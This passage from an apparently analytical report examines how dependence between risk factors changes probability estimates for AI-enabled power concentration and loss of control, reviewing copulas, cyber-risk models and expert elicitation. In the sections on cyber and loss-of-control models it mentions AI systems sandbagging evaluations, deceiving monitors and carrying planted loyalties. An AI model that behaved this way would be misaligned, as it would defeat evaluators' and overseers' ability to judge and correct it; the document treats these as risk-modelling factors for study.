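|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 6.3 | 75 |
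| 5% | 4.9 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 13 | 370 | 750,000 |

*Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) finds the same pattern in a Gaussian copula for basketball players' points, rebounds and assists. As the thresholds for points and rebounds rise, the probability that a player exceeds all three thresholds rises relative to its value under independence. This relative probability rises faster when the threshold for assists is also high.

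The largest ratios apply to very small probabilities. With three factors at 1% each, the joint probability is 0.037% under the copula and 0.0001% under independence. That difference could matter for an outcome as bad as permanent, unchecked power, though a forecaster might reasonably treat both probabilities as negligible for less severe outcomes.

Analysts partly choose how many factors to include, so they can easily trigger this effect by accident. If they keep adding detail to a scenario and multiplying the marginal probabilities, they can make almost any outcome look impossible. Suppose an analyst divides a path to power into ten steps and gives each a 20% chance. Multiplying these gives a probability of about one in ten million that all ten occur. With a correlation of 0.5 between the steps, the probability is 0.84%, or about one in 120.

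### Choosing a different copula

The choice of copula family matters little at 20% but a great deal further into the tail. The next table compares the Gaussian, t and Gumbel copulas for three factors, using the parameters from the previous section, which give each copula a Kendall's tau of one third.

| Probability of each factor | Independence | Gaussian | Student t | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
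| 20% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 5% (95th percentile) | 0.0125% | 0.50% | 0.88% | 1.7% |
| 1% (99th percentile) | 0.0001% | 0.037% | 0.14% | 0.32% |
| 0.1% (99.9th percentile) | 0.0000001% | 0.00094% | 0.012% | 0.032% |

The t copula gives a tail probability 1.1 times the Gaussian's in the first row and 13 times in the last. The gap also widens with more factors. In the example with five investments, Embrechts and colleagues calculate that all five would have extreme losses on the same day about once in 51 years under the Gaussian copula, and about once every five years under a t copula with three degrees of freedom.

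For events with a 20% probability, the strength of the dependence matters more than the copula family. Raising the Gaussian correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the joint probability from 5.0% to 10%, while switching to the Gumbel copula increases it only to 7.7%. For events with a 1% probability, the family matters more, since the stronger correlation gives a joint probability of 0.22% and the Gumbel copula gives 0.32%.

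The row that applies depends on how the forecaster defines the events. In the previous section's invented distribution of leads, a lead of more than 12 months has a 20% probability, and a lead of more than 34 months has a 1% probability. A forecaster who thinks only a lead of almost three years would be dangerous needs to consider the copula family carefully.

Even in finance, data often cannot settle which copula to use. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette find that most pairs of currencies and of major stocks are compatible with a Gaussian copula, but they also cannot reject a t copula with enough degrees of freedom. They warn that when the correlation is high, the Gaussian copula could miss up to three in five joint extreme events.

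*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends a copula with upper tail dependence, such as the Gumbel, when joint large losses matter, as with natural catastrophes. For AI, the choice of copula depends on whether runaway automation or government intervention would dominate at the extremes. Running the model with and without upper tail dependence shows whether the choice affects the result.

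### When the marginals matter more

A forecaster's 20% estimate of a factor's marginal probability could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and an error of that size can matter as much as an error in the dependence. The table gives the probability that all three factors occur under a Gaussian copula, with the same marginal probability for each factor.

| Each marginal | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
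|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 10.1% | 17.2% |

Starting from the middle row with a correlation of 0.5, either raising every marginal to 30% or raising the correlation to 0.8 roughly doubles the joint probability. Stronger dependence magnifies errors in the marginals less, because once the first factor has occurred, the others are likely too. Doubling the marginals from 10% to 20% multiplies the joint probability by eight under independence, but by only about 2.5 when the correlation is 0.8.

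For rarer events, ignoring dependence usually causes a larger error than misestimating the marginals. With marginals of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, doubling the marginals triples the joint probability, while assuming independence understates it by a factor of 40.

Errors in the marginals matter more in three situations:

- **Any one factor is enough.** With a correlation of 0.5, changing the marginals from 10% to 30% raises the probability of at least one factor from 22% to 53%. With marginals of 20%, changing the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 raises it only from 31% to 45%.
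- **One factor is much less likely than the others.** If outside checks have only a 2% chance of failing, no assumption about dependence can raise the probability of all three above 2%.
- **All the factors are likely.** The Fréchet bounds are then narrow, so dependence has little room to change the result.

These comparisons also depend on what stays fixed when a marginal changes. In the scenario tree, raising the probability of a large lead from 20% to 30% while keeping the conditional probabilities fixed increases the joint probability from 6% to 9%. It also raises the marginal probability of exclusive access to 23.75%, because a lead makes exclusive access more likely. A copula would keep that marginal at 20% and change the conditional probabilities instead. The tree suits a forecaster who has learned something new about leads, while the copula suits one who is confident about how often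 exclusive access occurs overall.

### Reporting a range

A single joint probability hides all of these choices. A forecaster can report them in a few steps, shown here with the three-factor example:

1. State whether the outcome needs all the factors, some of them or any one. Then give the result under independence and the Fréchet bounds. If all three are needed, these are 0.8% and a range of 0 to 20%.
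2. Choose a low, a middle and a high level of dependence, and translate each into conditional probabilities that people can judge.
3. Recalculate with lower and higher marginals, first separately from the changes in dependence and then together with them.
4. If any event has a probability below about 5%, repeat the calculation with a copula that has upper tail dependence.
5. Report the middle result, the range, and the assumption that changes the result most.

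The second step keeps the range from being arbitrary. Few people have a view on whether a correlation should be 0.2 or 0.8, but they can often say which row of the next table seems wrong.

| Correlation | X, given L | C, given L and X | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 36% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 57% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 78% | 10.0% |

If a forecaster finds all three rows believable, the report could give a probability of about 5%, with a range of 2% to 10% for uncertainty about dependence. If each marginal probability could also be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the range widens to between 0.4% and 17%. The ends of this wider range are less plausible than the middle because they require the errors in the marginals and in the dependence to go in the same direction.

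Someone who needs one number for a decision should average the joint probabilities, not the correlations. Weighting the three rows equally gives an average joint probability of 5.7%. Using the average correlation of 0.5 gives 5.0%, which is too low because the joint probability rises faster at high correlations than at low ones.

Frahm (2018) faced the same kind of uncertainty in *How Often Is the Financial Market Going to Collapse?*, which estimates the risk that the G7 stock markets collapse together. The estimates were very sensitive to the tail index, which measures how common extreme daily returns are, so Frahm calculated several scenarios. In the worst one, the probability of a collapse within ten years was above 50%. A worst case like this is useful alongside the other scenarios, but on its own it would mislead readers as much as a single central estimate would.

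Reporting several results also helps separate chance in the world from gaps in knowledge. Touzet and colleagues describe a scale, developed by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, that runs from identifying a hazard to presenting a family of risk curves, each showing the probability that harm exceeds any given level. A single curve mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, while the distance between several curves shows how much experts or data sources disagree. Touzet and colleagues recommend the upper levels of this scale for high-stakes decisions about AI. With only three yes-or-no factors, a separate joint probability for each plausible level of dependence serves the same purpose as a family of curves.

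## How published AI risk models handle dependence

Researchers have built quantitative models of how attackers could use AI to break into computer systems and how humans could lose control of advanced AI. These models don't cover AI-enabled power concentration, but like a model of that risk, they have to combine uncertain steps that affect one another.

Two kinds of dependence matter in AI risk models. The events may be related, as when a skilled attacker is more likely to succeed at every step. The errors in the estimates may also be related, as when an expert who underestimates AI gets every step wrong in the same direction. A model can represent one kind well and leave out the other.

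### The SaferAI method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They intend it for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it in depth only on cyber offence. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
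2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of each step in an attack, and the damage if the attack succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had AI that could solve harder and harder benchmark tasks.
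6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for annual harm.

The last step uses a Bayesian network in which gates join the parts of an attack. An AND gate requires every part to succeed, and an OR gate requires at least one. A CHOICE gate also requires only one success, but the attacker must pick one option and cannot try the others if it fails.

Suppose one way of stealing data works 40% of the time and another works 30% of the time, and the two are independent. If the attacker needs both to work, an AND gate gives a 12% chance of success. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, an OR gate gives 58%. If the attacker can try only one, a CHOICE gate gives between 30% and 40%, depending on which option attackers prefer. Attempts to seize power may often resemble a CHOICE gate, since an executive caught planting a secret loyalty probably won't get to try something else.

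The method also avoids counting a shared step twice. Suppose two attack paths both begin with the same break-in, which succeeds half the time, and each then needs one further step with a 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one path works is 50% × (1 − 0.6²) = 32%, because a failed break-in blocks both. Treating the paths as independent, each with a 20% chance of success, would give 36%.

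Murray and colleagues represent the uncertainty in each estimated probability with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and use a stretched version for quantities such as the number of attackers. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from every curve, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. Each repetition uses a single expert's answers, so that expert's optimism or pessimism carries through the whole model.

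When several steps share a known cause, such as the attacker's skill, the method adds a parent node for it. Murray and colleagues suggest copulas for events that seem related without an identifiable cause, but they leave copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity. Those models therefore assume zero dependence where no cause has been identified.

They also acknowledge that they do not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although better odds should attract more people. Suppose defences are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong defences attract 100 attacks a year, of which 2% succeed, while weak ones attract 300, of which 6% succeed. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate gives 200 × 4% = 8 successes a year, but the true average is 10 because most attacks happen when they are most likely to work. The same omission would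 also matter for coups if, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, leaders consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks on small firms and the disruption of infrastructure. Each attack is divided into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated annual damage. All four kinds of input (the number of attackers, attempts, success rates and damage) contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

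In these models, the benchmark score is a common cause. A higher score raises the success probabilities of many tactics together and can also raise the number of attackers. This captures much of the dependence that comes from AI capability. But once a user fixes the score, the models have no comparable variable for other shared influences, such as a careless victim who is easier to attack at every stage.

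Experts estimated each tactic's probability of success given success in the previous one. According to the report, conditioning on the previous tactic alone gives the right overall probability because the attack fails if any tactic fails, but that reason is not sufficient. Power concentration in the illustrative three-factor example also requires every factor, but in the scenario tree, conditioning the probability of failed checks on exclusive access alone gave a joint probability of 4.5% instead of 6%.

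The shortcut works if success at one step guarantees that every earlier step succeeded, as in an attack that stops at its first failure. A formula that Murray and colleagues quote from another research group has this property. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it. The last probability doesn't need to be conditioned on existence too, because nobody can misuse a capability that doesn't exist. The drivers of power concentration are not nested like this. A few people can have exclusive access without a large lead, so forecasters need to be told about both.

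The cyber models also do not allow every calculation that a full Bayesian network does. Murray and colleagues note that users cannot calculate the probability of success in one tactic given success in another. The models estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but they could not support the kind of updating shown earlier, where learning of a large lead changed the probability of failed checks.

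Treating each tactic as either a success or a failure hides further dependence. Some models give reconnaissance a 100% chance of success because an attacker can always gather some information. But better reconnaissance makes later steps easier, so experts have to account for its quality when they estimate those steps. A yes-or-no variable for "large lead" has the same problem. If checks are weaker against a three-year lead than a one-year lead, forecasters have to average over the possible lengths in their heads.

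A different common cause could affect all nine models at once. Evaluators may fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Either would make the benchmark scores, and therefore the risk estimates, too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if a model included it, would outweigh every other parameter. Such a failure would also matter for power concentration, because a project that conceals its best systems would appear to have a small lead and harmless access rules.

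### Networks for setting cyber thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, often in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that are hard to measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn such phrases into probabilities. Its sample threshold concerns AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt. The paper illustrates part of this threshold with phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over information. One variable, the growth in phishing caused by AI, has four possible levels. The probability of each level could depend on how easily attackers can get suitable AI tools and how well defenders detect phishing.

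This approach makes dependence easier to inspect than a single overall estimate does, because every arrow is a claim that someone can dispute. It can also combine expert judgment with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. For example, a 20% probability of success with a weight of ten cases counts as two successes in ten attempts. If four of the next ten real attempts succeed, the estimate rises to 6/20, or 30%.

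There have been almost no real attempts at power concentration against which to check the experts' estimates. Their 20% would therefore stay at 20% however much weight it was given, and a wrong arrow in the network would be as likely to go uncorrected as a wrong probability. Jackson and colleagues point to the successful use of Bayesian networks in other fields with sparse data, such as ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants. But engineers understand ships and chemical plants well enough to work out many of the links between failures, while the links between an AI company's lead and a legislature's response are much more open to dispute.

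Their proposed tests of a network are more useful here. Some need no record of outcomes, such as checking whether the arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold and whether an important variable is missing. Others compare the network's results with red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, or with later incidents. Researchers could run the first kind of test today on a network for power concentration. The second kind would have to rely on lesser events, such as a company restricting its own staff's access to a model.

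### Models of losing control of AI

A bowtie diagram places an unwanted event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. A preprint from June 2026 uses one to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The diagram has six threats, including deceptive AI and the malicious use of AI, with two or three barriers against each. The model multiplies the probability of each threat by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds up the six results. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 12.8%, with 90% of the results between 11.3% and 14.4%.

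The model assumes that barriers fail independently, and its simulation also draws every input independently. Readers can use the published inputs to recalculate the result without either assumption.

| Assumption | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| Central inputs, barriers fail independently | 12.4% |
| Central inputs, barriers against each threat fail together as often as possible | 37.7% |
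| Every input at the low end of its range, barriers fail independently | 4.3% |
| Every input at the high end of its range, barriers fail independently | 30.1% |

The second row covers dependence between events. If one weakness can defeat every barrier against a threat, the probability of losing control could triple even if the individual failure rates stay the same. This is an upper limit, but some positive dependence is likely, since an AI system that can deceive its monitors might also get through its alignment training unchanged.

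The last two rows concern dependence between errors. The simulation draws its 23 inputs independently, so overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, which is why the published interval is only about three percentage points wide. They would not cancel if the experts behind the inputs shared a bias toward optimism or pessimism about AI, so the narrow interval is little evidence that the risk is known precisely.

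Positive dependence between the threats would instead lower the estimate of total risk. The model adds the probabilities of the six threats as if only one could occur, which gives a central estimate of 12.4%. Treating the threats as independent would lower this to 11.8%, and it would fall further if they tended to occur together. They probably would, because limits on computing power protect against three of the six, and if those limits failed, protection against all three would weaken at once.

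The consequences on the right of the diagram overlap too. The model multiplies each consequence's probability by a severity score out of 10 and adds the results, although an infrastructure collapse and an economic breakdown could easily happen together. Given a loss of control, the published inputs produce a total of about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 because it multiplies that total by the roughly 13% chance of losing control.

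Earlier modelers had tried to improve on long chains of multiplied probabilities. One Bayesian network put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. Its author argued that chains go wrong when they leave out some of an event's causes. In a simple example, advanced AI has a 30% chance of being feasible, and people have an 80% chance of building it if it is, so the chance that they build it is 24%. The example then adds a 60% probability that people have an incentive to build it. If the AI is feasible, they have a 90% chance of building it with the incentive and a 5% chance without it, which lowers the overall chance to about 17%.

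This drop comes from a change in the inputs, although the author attributed it to the missing variable. Under the new figures, people build feasible AI 56% of the time (60% × 90% + 40% × 5%), not 80%. If 80% was already the right average over worlds with and without the incentive, adding the incentive to the model cannot change the total. Drawing a fuller network is useful because it may lead someone to notice that their 80% was too high, but that does not show that the shorter chain was calculated incorrectly.

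Another group turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model in the software Analytica. Users could enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose median estimate of the risk was about 9%. The model also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise, to show how far they disagreed.

Researchers who discussed this model at a workshop found the later premises hard to estimate because the earlier ones covered very different scenarios. In some, alignment is difficult but some projects have succeeded at it, so aligned systems are available for defence. In others, every system is misaligned, or one improves too quickly for anyone to respond. A single conditional probability has to average over all of these. "One project gains a large lead" has the same problem, because the project could belong to a cautious government or a reckless company.

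### Is dependence worth modeling?

The report on open problems by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts and covers risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. They found that most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

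The report also gives a reason modelers might still assume independence. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters, from ten pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten. Estimating dependence for every pair could add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. Experts' workload is already heavy. In the ransomware model for small firms, Murray and colleagues asked each expert for 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Asking about every pair at every level would require 225 more.

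This is a good reason not to estimate 45 separate correlations, but a weaker reason to assume independence, which means treating all 45 as certainly zero. If a forecaster gives equal weight to correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three-factor example, the average probability that all three factors occur is about 4.5% under a Gaussian copula, compared with 0.8% under independence. Even a forecaster equally unsure between 0.2 and −0.2 should raise the estimate slightly, to 1.1%, because the positive correlation raises the joint probability more than the negative one lowers it.

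A forecaster could instead use fewer factors, directly estimating the chance that one project has a large lead and only a few people have access to its best systems, rather than estimating L, X and the relationship between them. If that chance is 10% and checks then fail 60% of the time, the result is 6%. This matches the full tree but requires only two estimates. Murray and colleagues give another reason to prefer broad questions. When experts estimate narrow steps, each may imagine a different way for events to unfold, and their combined answers may not describe any coherent scenario.

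A forecaster who combines factors still has to account for their dependence mentally. Multiplying two 20% probabilities to estimate the combined probability gives 4%, which is correct only if the factors are independent. Combining factors also makes it harder to evaluate a policy that affects only one of them, such as a rule that guarantees auditors access to the strongest models.

The other alternative is to build several competing models. The workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need more than one. Jackson and colleagues compare this to climate science and epidemiology, where researchers average the predictions of many models and give more weight to those with better track records. No model of power concentration has a track record, so choosing the weights would require another judgment. Agreement between models is also reassuring only if they make different assumptions,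 because five models that all assume independence could produce similar estimates that are all far too low.

The workshop report suggests that models with different risk estimates may still agree on which policies work best. That can happen, but models with the same risk estimates can also disagree on which policies work best. An earlier section gave two networks with the same joint distribution for L, X and C. In one, a large lead helps cause exclusive access and the failure of checks, while in the other, a hidden cause produces all three. Both put the probability of exclusive access and failed checks occurring together at 9%. Suppose a government can either prevent any project from gaining a large lead or halve the chance that checks fail.

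| Probability of exclusive access and failed checks | Lead helps cause the others | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 9% | 9% |
| Prevent a large lead | 3.75% | 9% |
| Halve the chance that checks fail | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Preventing a lead is the better policy in the first network but useless in the second. Running both would at least show policymakers that their choice depends on an unsettled question about causes.

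For power concentration, I think the best compromise is to build a small model with one rough parameter for dependence, such as a single shared cause or a common correlation, and run a few versions of it, including one that assumes the factors are independent. If the result barely changes between versions, as will often happen when all the factors are likely, the modeler can drop the parameter. When each factor is unlikely and the outcome requires all of them, the parameter will usually matter too much to leave out, even if nobody can estimate it well.

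### Adapting these models to power concentration

A model of power concentration could easily use several features of the cyber models. It could estimate attempts separately from their chances of success, include parent nodes for known common causes, and represent plans that rule one another out with CHOICE gates. It could also include a variable for whether outsiders are underestimating the strongest AI systems.

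The cyber models would need a different measure of risk to cover attempts to seize extreme power. Ransomware attacks happen often enough for average annual damage to be a useful figure. Attempts to seize extreme power would be few, and one success could be permanent, so the important figure is the probability of at least one success. For three attempts with a 10% chance each, that probability is 27% if they are independent, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together. A failed attempt might also lower the next one's chance of success by leading to stronger checks, or raise it by showing the next group what to avoid.

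Benchmarks can measure how well an AI system finds software vulnerabilities, but no standard test measures whether a court would resist a president or an army would obey an unlawful order. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model experimentally when nobody can check the whole, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers. Researchers could test whether auditors can find a loyalty planted in an AI system. The results would inform one part of the estimate for C, but estimates for most of the political steps would still depend on judgment.

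The hardest feature to represent is how people respond to one another. The cyber models include little about how defenders might adapt, partly because attackers are expected to adopt AI faster. In a struggle for power, these responses may decide the outcome. Suppose a government notices half of all large leads, and exclusive access follows 30% of the leads it notices and 70% of those it misses. The average is then 50%, as in the scenario tree. A company that understands this has a reason to hide its lead. If the government then notices only 20% of leads, the probability of exclusive access after a lead rises to 62%. The probability of all three factors rises from 6% to about 7.4%, assuming checks still fail 60% of the time after a lead and exclusive access.

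Jackson and colleagues describe several ways to include such reactions, such as separate variables for each period, explicit rules for how defenders respond, or simulations of many interacting agents. All of these need more parameters, and for power concentration there would be little evidence for setting them. They also describe a simpler option, which is to keep the model static but revise it whenever an important assumption changes. This requires modelers to record the reason for each probability. For example, if the 50% probability of exclusive access assumes that a government would notice half of all large leads, evidence that companies are hiding their progress is a reason to revise that probability immediately.

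## How to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities

In the scenario tree, exclusive access has a 50% probability after a large lead. Someone has to estimate such numbers, and the wording of the question can change the answer. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a limitation of Bayesian networks. (Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events they rate at 20% happen.) *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that practical tools for turning expert knowledge into probability distributions are still a long way off, partly because some methods handle only one variable at a time.

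### Five question formats

The table gives a sample question in each of five formats. To make the formats comparable, it also shows how someone would answer if their beliefs matched a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. L and X have their usual 20% probabilities, and the lead and the pace of growth follow the invented distributions from the section on copulas.

| Format | Sample question | Answer | What it feeds |
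|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Suppose you learn that one project has a large lead. What is the probability that only a few people can use the strongest systems? | 44% | Scenario tree, Bayesian network |
| Joint probability | What is the probability that one project has a large lead and only a few people can use the strongest systems? | 8.7% | Scenario tree, copula |
| Conditional quantile | Suppose the lead turns out to be 12 months, your 80th percentile. Where in your original distribution is your new median for the pace of growth? | 66th percentile | Copula, vine |
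| Concordance | Picture two possible futures. If the first has the longer lead, what is the probability that it also has the faster growth? | 67% | Copula |
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation between the lead and the pace of growth, from −1 to 1? | 0.48 | Copula |

A conditional probability can go straight into a tree or a network. The other formats usually need a conversion, which assumes a particular copula.

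Concordance questions are easiest to answer when there is a real population to draw from. In *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Reilly (1999) give the example of choosing two men at random and asking for the probability that A is shorter than B, given that A weighs less. They contrast this with a question about the size of an endangered frog population and the temperature of its habitat. There may be only one such population, so the expert has to imagine a second. They warn that the format may be less useful for one-off events.

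The copula describes how one country's possible futures differ, so forecasters have to judge whether, of two such futures, the one with fewer leading AI developers is also likely to have weaker courts. Asking the same question about two countries is easier, because forecasters can look at real examples, but the answer describes how countries differ from one another. Small, well-governed countries might have few AI developers and strong courts, even if a runaway lead would weaken the courts in any of them.

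For yes-or-no events, a verbal scale is another option. Analysts of human error use a technique called THERP, in which an expert picks one of five levels of dependence and a formula converts it:

P(B | A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (1 + K)

K is 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for medium, 19 for low and infinite for none. If B has a 20% probability by itself, the five levels give conditional probabilities of 100%, 60%, 31%, 24% and 20%. These values of K come from work on human reliability, and there is no particular reason to expect them to fit politics. The scale also has no level for negative dependence, so it cannot represent a government that responds to a large lead by opening up access.

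### What the experiments found

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), the main comparison of formats, tested six methods in two studies. Asking people directly for a correlation was the most accurate method and did not tend to produce mathematically inconsistent answers.

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which MBA students with some basic statistical training judged how height relates to weight, and how individual stocks and stock indices relate to one another. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six elicitation methods in accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. Concordance questions were reasonably accurate and rarely led to incoherent answers, and a seven-point verbal scale also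 did well.

An earlier pilot by Clemen and Reilly indicates roughly how large the errors are. They asked 58 business students to judge the dependence within three pairs of monthly financial returns, using direct correlation estimates, a concordance question and conditional quantile estimates.

| Pair of returns | Actual correlation | Direct | Concordance | Conditional quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
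| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

On average, the students ranked the pairs correctly in every question format. Individual answers were much less accurate, with an average error of about 0.25 in each format. In the three-factor example, a correlation of 0.5 gives a 5.0% probability that all three factors occur. An error of up to 0.25 in that correlation would give a probability anywhere from 2.4% to 9.0%.

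Asking forecasters directly for a correlation may not outperform other methods when the subject is AI-enabled power concentration. The students tested had studied correlation, and they were judging familiar quantities such as height, weight and share prices. Werner and colleagues call the evidence for statistical formats a signal rather than a strong conclusion, because researchers have often tested these formats only on simple examples. Reviewers also disagree about what a 1982 experiment by Gokhale and Press showed. Clemen and Reilly cite it as evidence that people with statistical training can judge a correlation from a scatterplot reasonably well, while Werner and colleagues cite it as evidence that even trained statisticians find this difficult.

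Errors were larger in a harder test. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked 14 graduate students and researchers how sulphur dioxide from groups of power stations in Alabama relates to fine particles in the air. In one format, participants estimated conditional probabilities with up to five conditions at once, such as the probability that particle levels are above their median when emissions from three named groups are above theirs. In the other, they estimated one correlation directly, and then the ratio of each further correlation to the first. Each participant used one format on a model fitted to real data and the other on a model whose correlations the researchers had altered.

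| Average error in the correlations | Real data | Altered correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| One correlation, then ratios | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The correlation-based format did better only on the real data, where the relationships made more physical sense. This suggests that a good format helps only when people have some understanding of how the variables are connected. Participants who were good at expressing their uncertainty about single quantities were not reliably good at judging dependence, so a strong record on ordinary forecasting questions may not identify the best people to ask.

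People may also judge dependence by how often two quantities move in the same direction, rather than by their correlation. In four laboratory experiments by Ungeheuer and Weber (*The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*), participants diversified more when two stocks moved in the same direction less often, even if rare, extreme movements made the correlation higher. A forecaster who thinks this way about AI would base a correlation on ordinary leads and ordinary growth, so the answer would reveal little about extreme leads. A question about leads of more than three years covers the tail directly.

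For L, X and C, conditional probabilities are still the natural choice, even though they performed poorly in the experiments. A correlation between two yes-or-no events is ambiguous because it could describe the events themselves or the hidden scores behind them. For L and X in the tree, the first correlation is 0.375 and the second is 0.61. Training and display can also reduce the incoherence. Werner and colleagues report that Moskowitz and Sarin found similar problems in a 1983 study and greatly improved their experts' performance by giving them a table of joint probabilities to work with.

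Asking in more than one format is an easy safeguard. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging a person's answers across several methods can improve accuracy, though each extra method helps less. *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance* (Ramousse, Mendoza Lugo and colleagues, 2024) applies concordance questions to building management. The sample concordance question in the review by Werner and colleagues needs rewriting before use, because it compares the two variables within a single draw, as if asking whether a person's height exceeds their weight, whereas the formula beside it compares one draw with another.

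### Errors in conditional reasoning

People often give P(B | A) when asked for P(A | B), an error known as confusion of the inverse. In the scenario tree, checks have failed in 100% of the worlds with AI-enabled power concentration, because the model allows power concentration only where checks fail. But power concentration occurs in only 30% of the worlds where checks fail (6% out of 20%). Someone who has just read a detailed account of a coup may find the first relationship so vivid that they overestimate the second probability.

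The running example hides this error for L and X, since their equal marginals make both conditional probabilities 50%. In general, the two differ by the ratio of the marginals:

P(A | B) / P(B | A) = P(A) / P(B)

Asking for both directions and comparing them with this ratio will catch many reversals.

**Forecasters may update too little.** Carlsmith warned that readers of a long chain of premises may not fully take in the earlier ones. In the financial pilot, students underestimated both strong correlations in every format, which is consistent with that concern. Small underestimates compound along a chain. Suppose a large lead has a 20% probability, and a forecaster who had thought it through would give exclusive access 50% after a large lead and failed checks 60% after both. If the forecaster gives 35% and 40% instead, the probability of all three factors falls from 6% to 2.8%.

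It helps to ask forecasters what else would probably be true if the condition held. In the common-cause network, conditioning on a lead raises the probability of rapid automation from 25% to 62.5%. Answering that question first gives a forecaster a reason to raise the probability of exclusive access from 20% to 35%, which they might otherwise hardly change.

A forecaster asked for the probability of X given a large lead (L) may treat the condition as an intervention, picturing today's world with a large lead added and everything else unchanged. The answer is then the probability of X if a lead were imposed. In the common-cause network, that would be 20% instead of 35%, which would make the joint probability of L and X 4% instead of 7%.

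The wording of a question can affect whether forecasters consider how the condition came about. "Suppose you learn in 2031 that one project has a large lead" encourages them to consider this, while "suppose one project were given a large lead" does not. Policymakers who want to know the effects of a merger of AI projects should ask about them in a separate question that states who carries out the merger and why.

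When factors are positively related, the second and third errors both make them look closer to independent than they are. Two other biases have the opposite effect. Werner and colleagues describe illusory correlation, in which people see too strong a link between things that come to mind together. Stories about AI coups nearly always combine the risk factors. People also tend to overestimate the probability that several events all happen and underestimate the probability that at least one does, so a joint probability that a forecaster states directly is likely to be too high.

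### A protocol for conditional questions

A facilitator can guard against these errors by asking in a fixed order:

1. **Agree on the structure.** Settle which factors belong in the model and which affect one another before discussing any numbers.
2. **Define the events.** Give each one a date, a threshold and a source that will decide whether it happened.
3. **Ask for the marginals**, P(L) and P(X).
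4. **Ask for both conditional probabilities**, P(X | L) and P(X | not L).
5. **Check the answers** against the rule P(X) = P(X | L) × P(L) + P(X | not L) × P(not L).
6. **Show the forecaster the joint probabilities** that the answers imply, as numbers of worlds out of 100.
7. **Let the forecaster revise**, and record the reason for each change.

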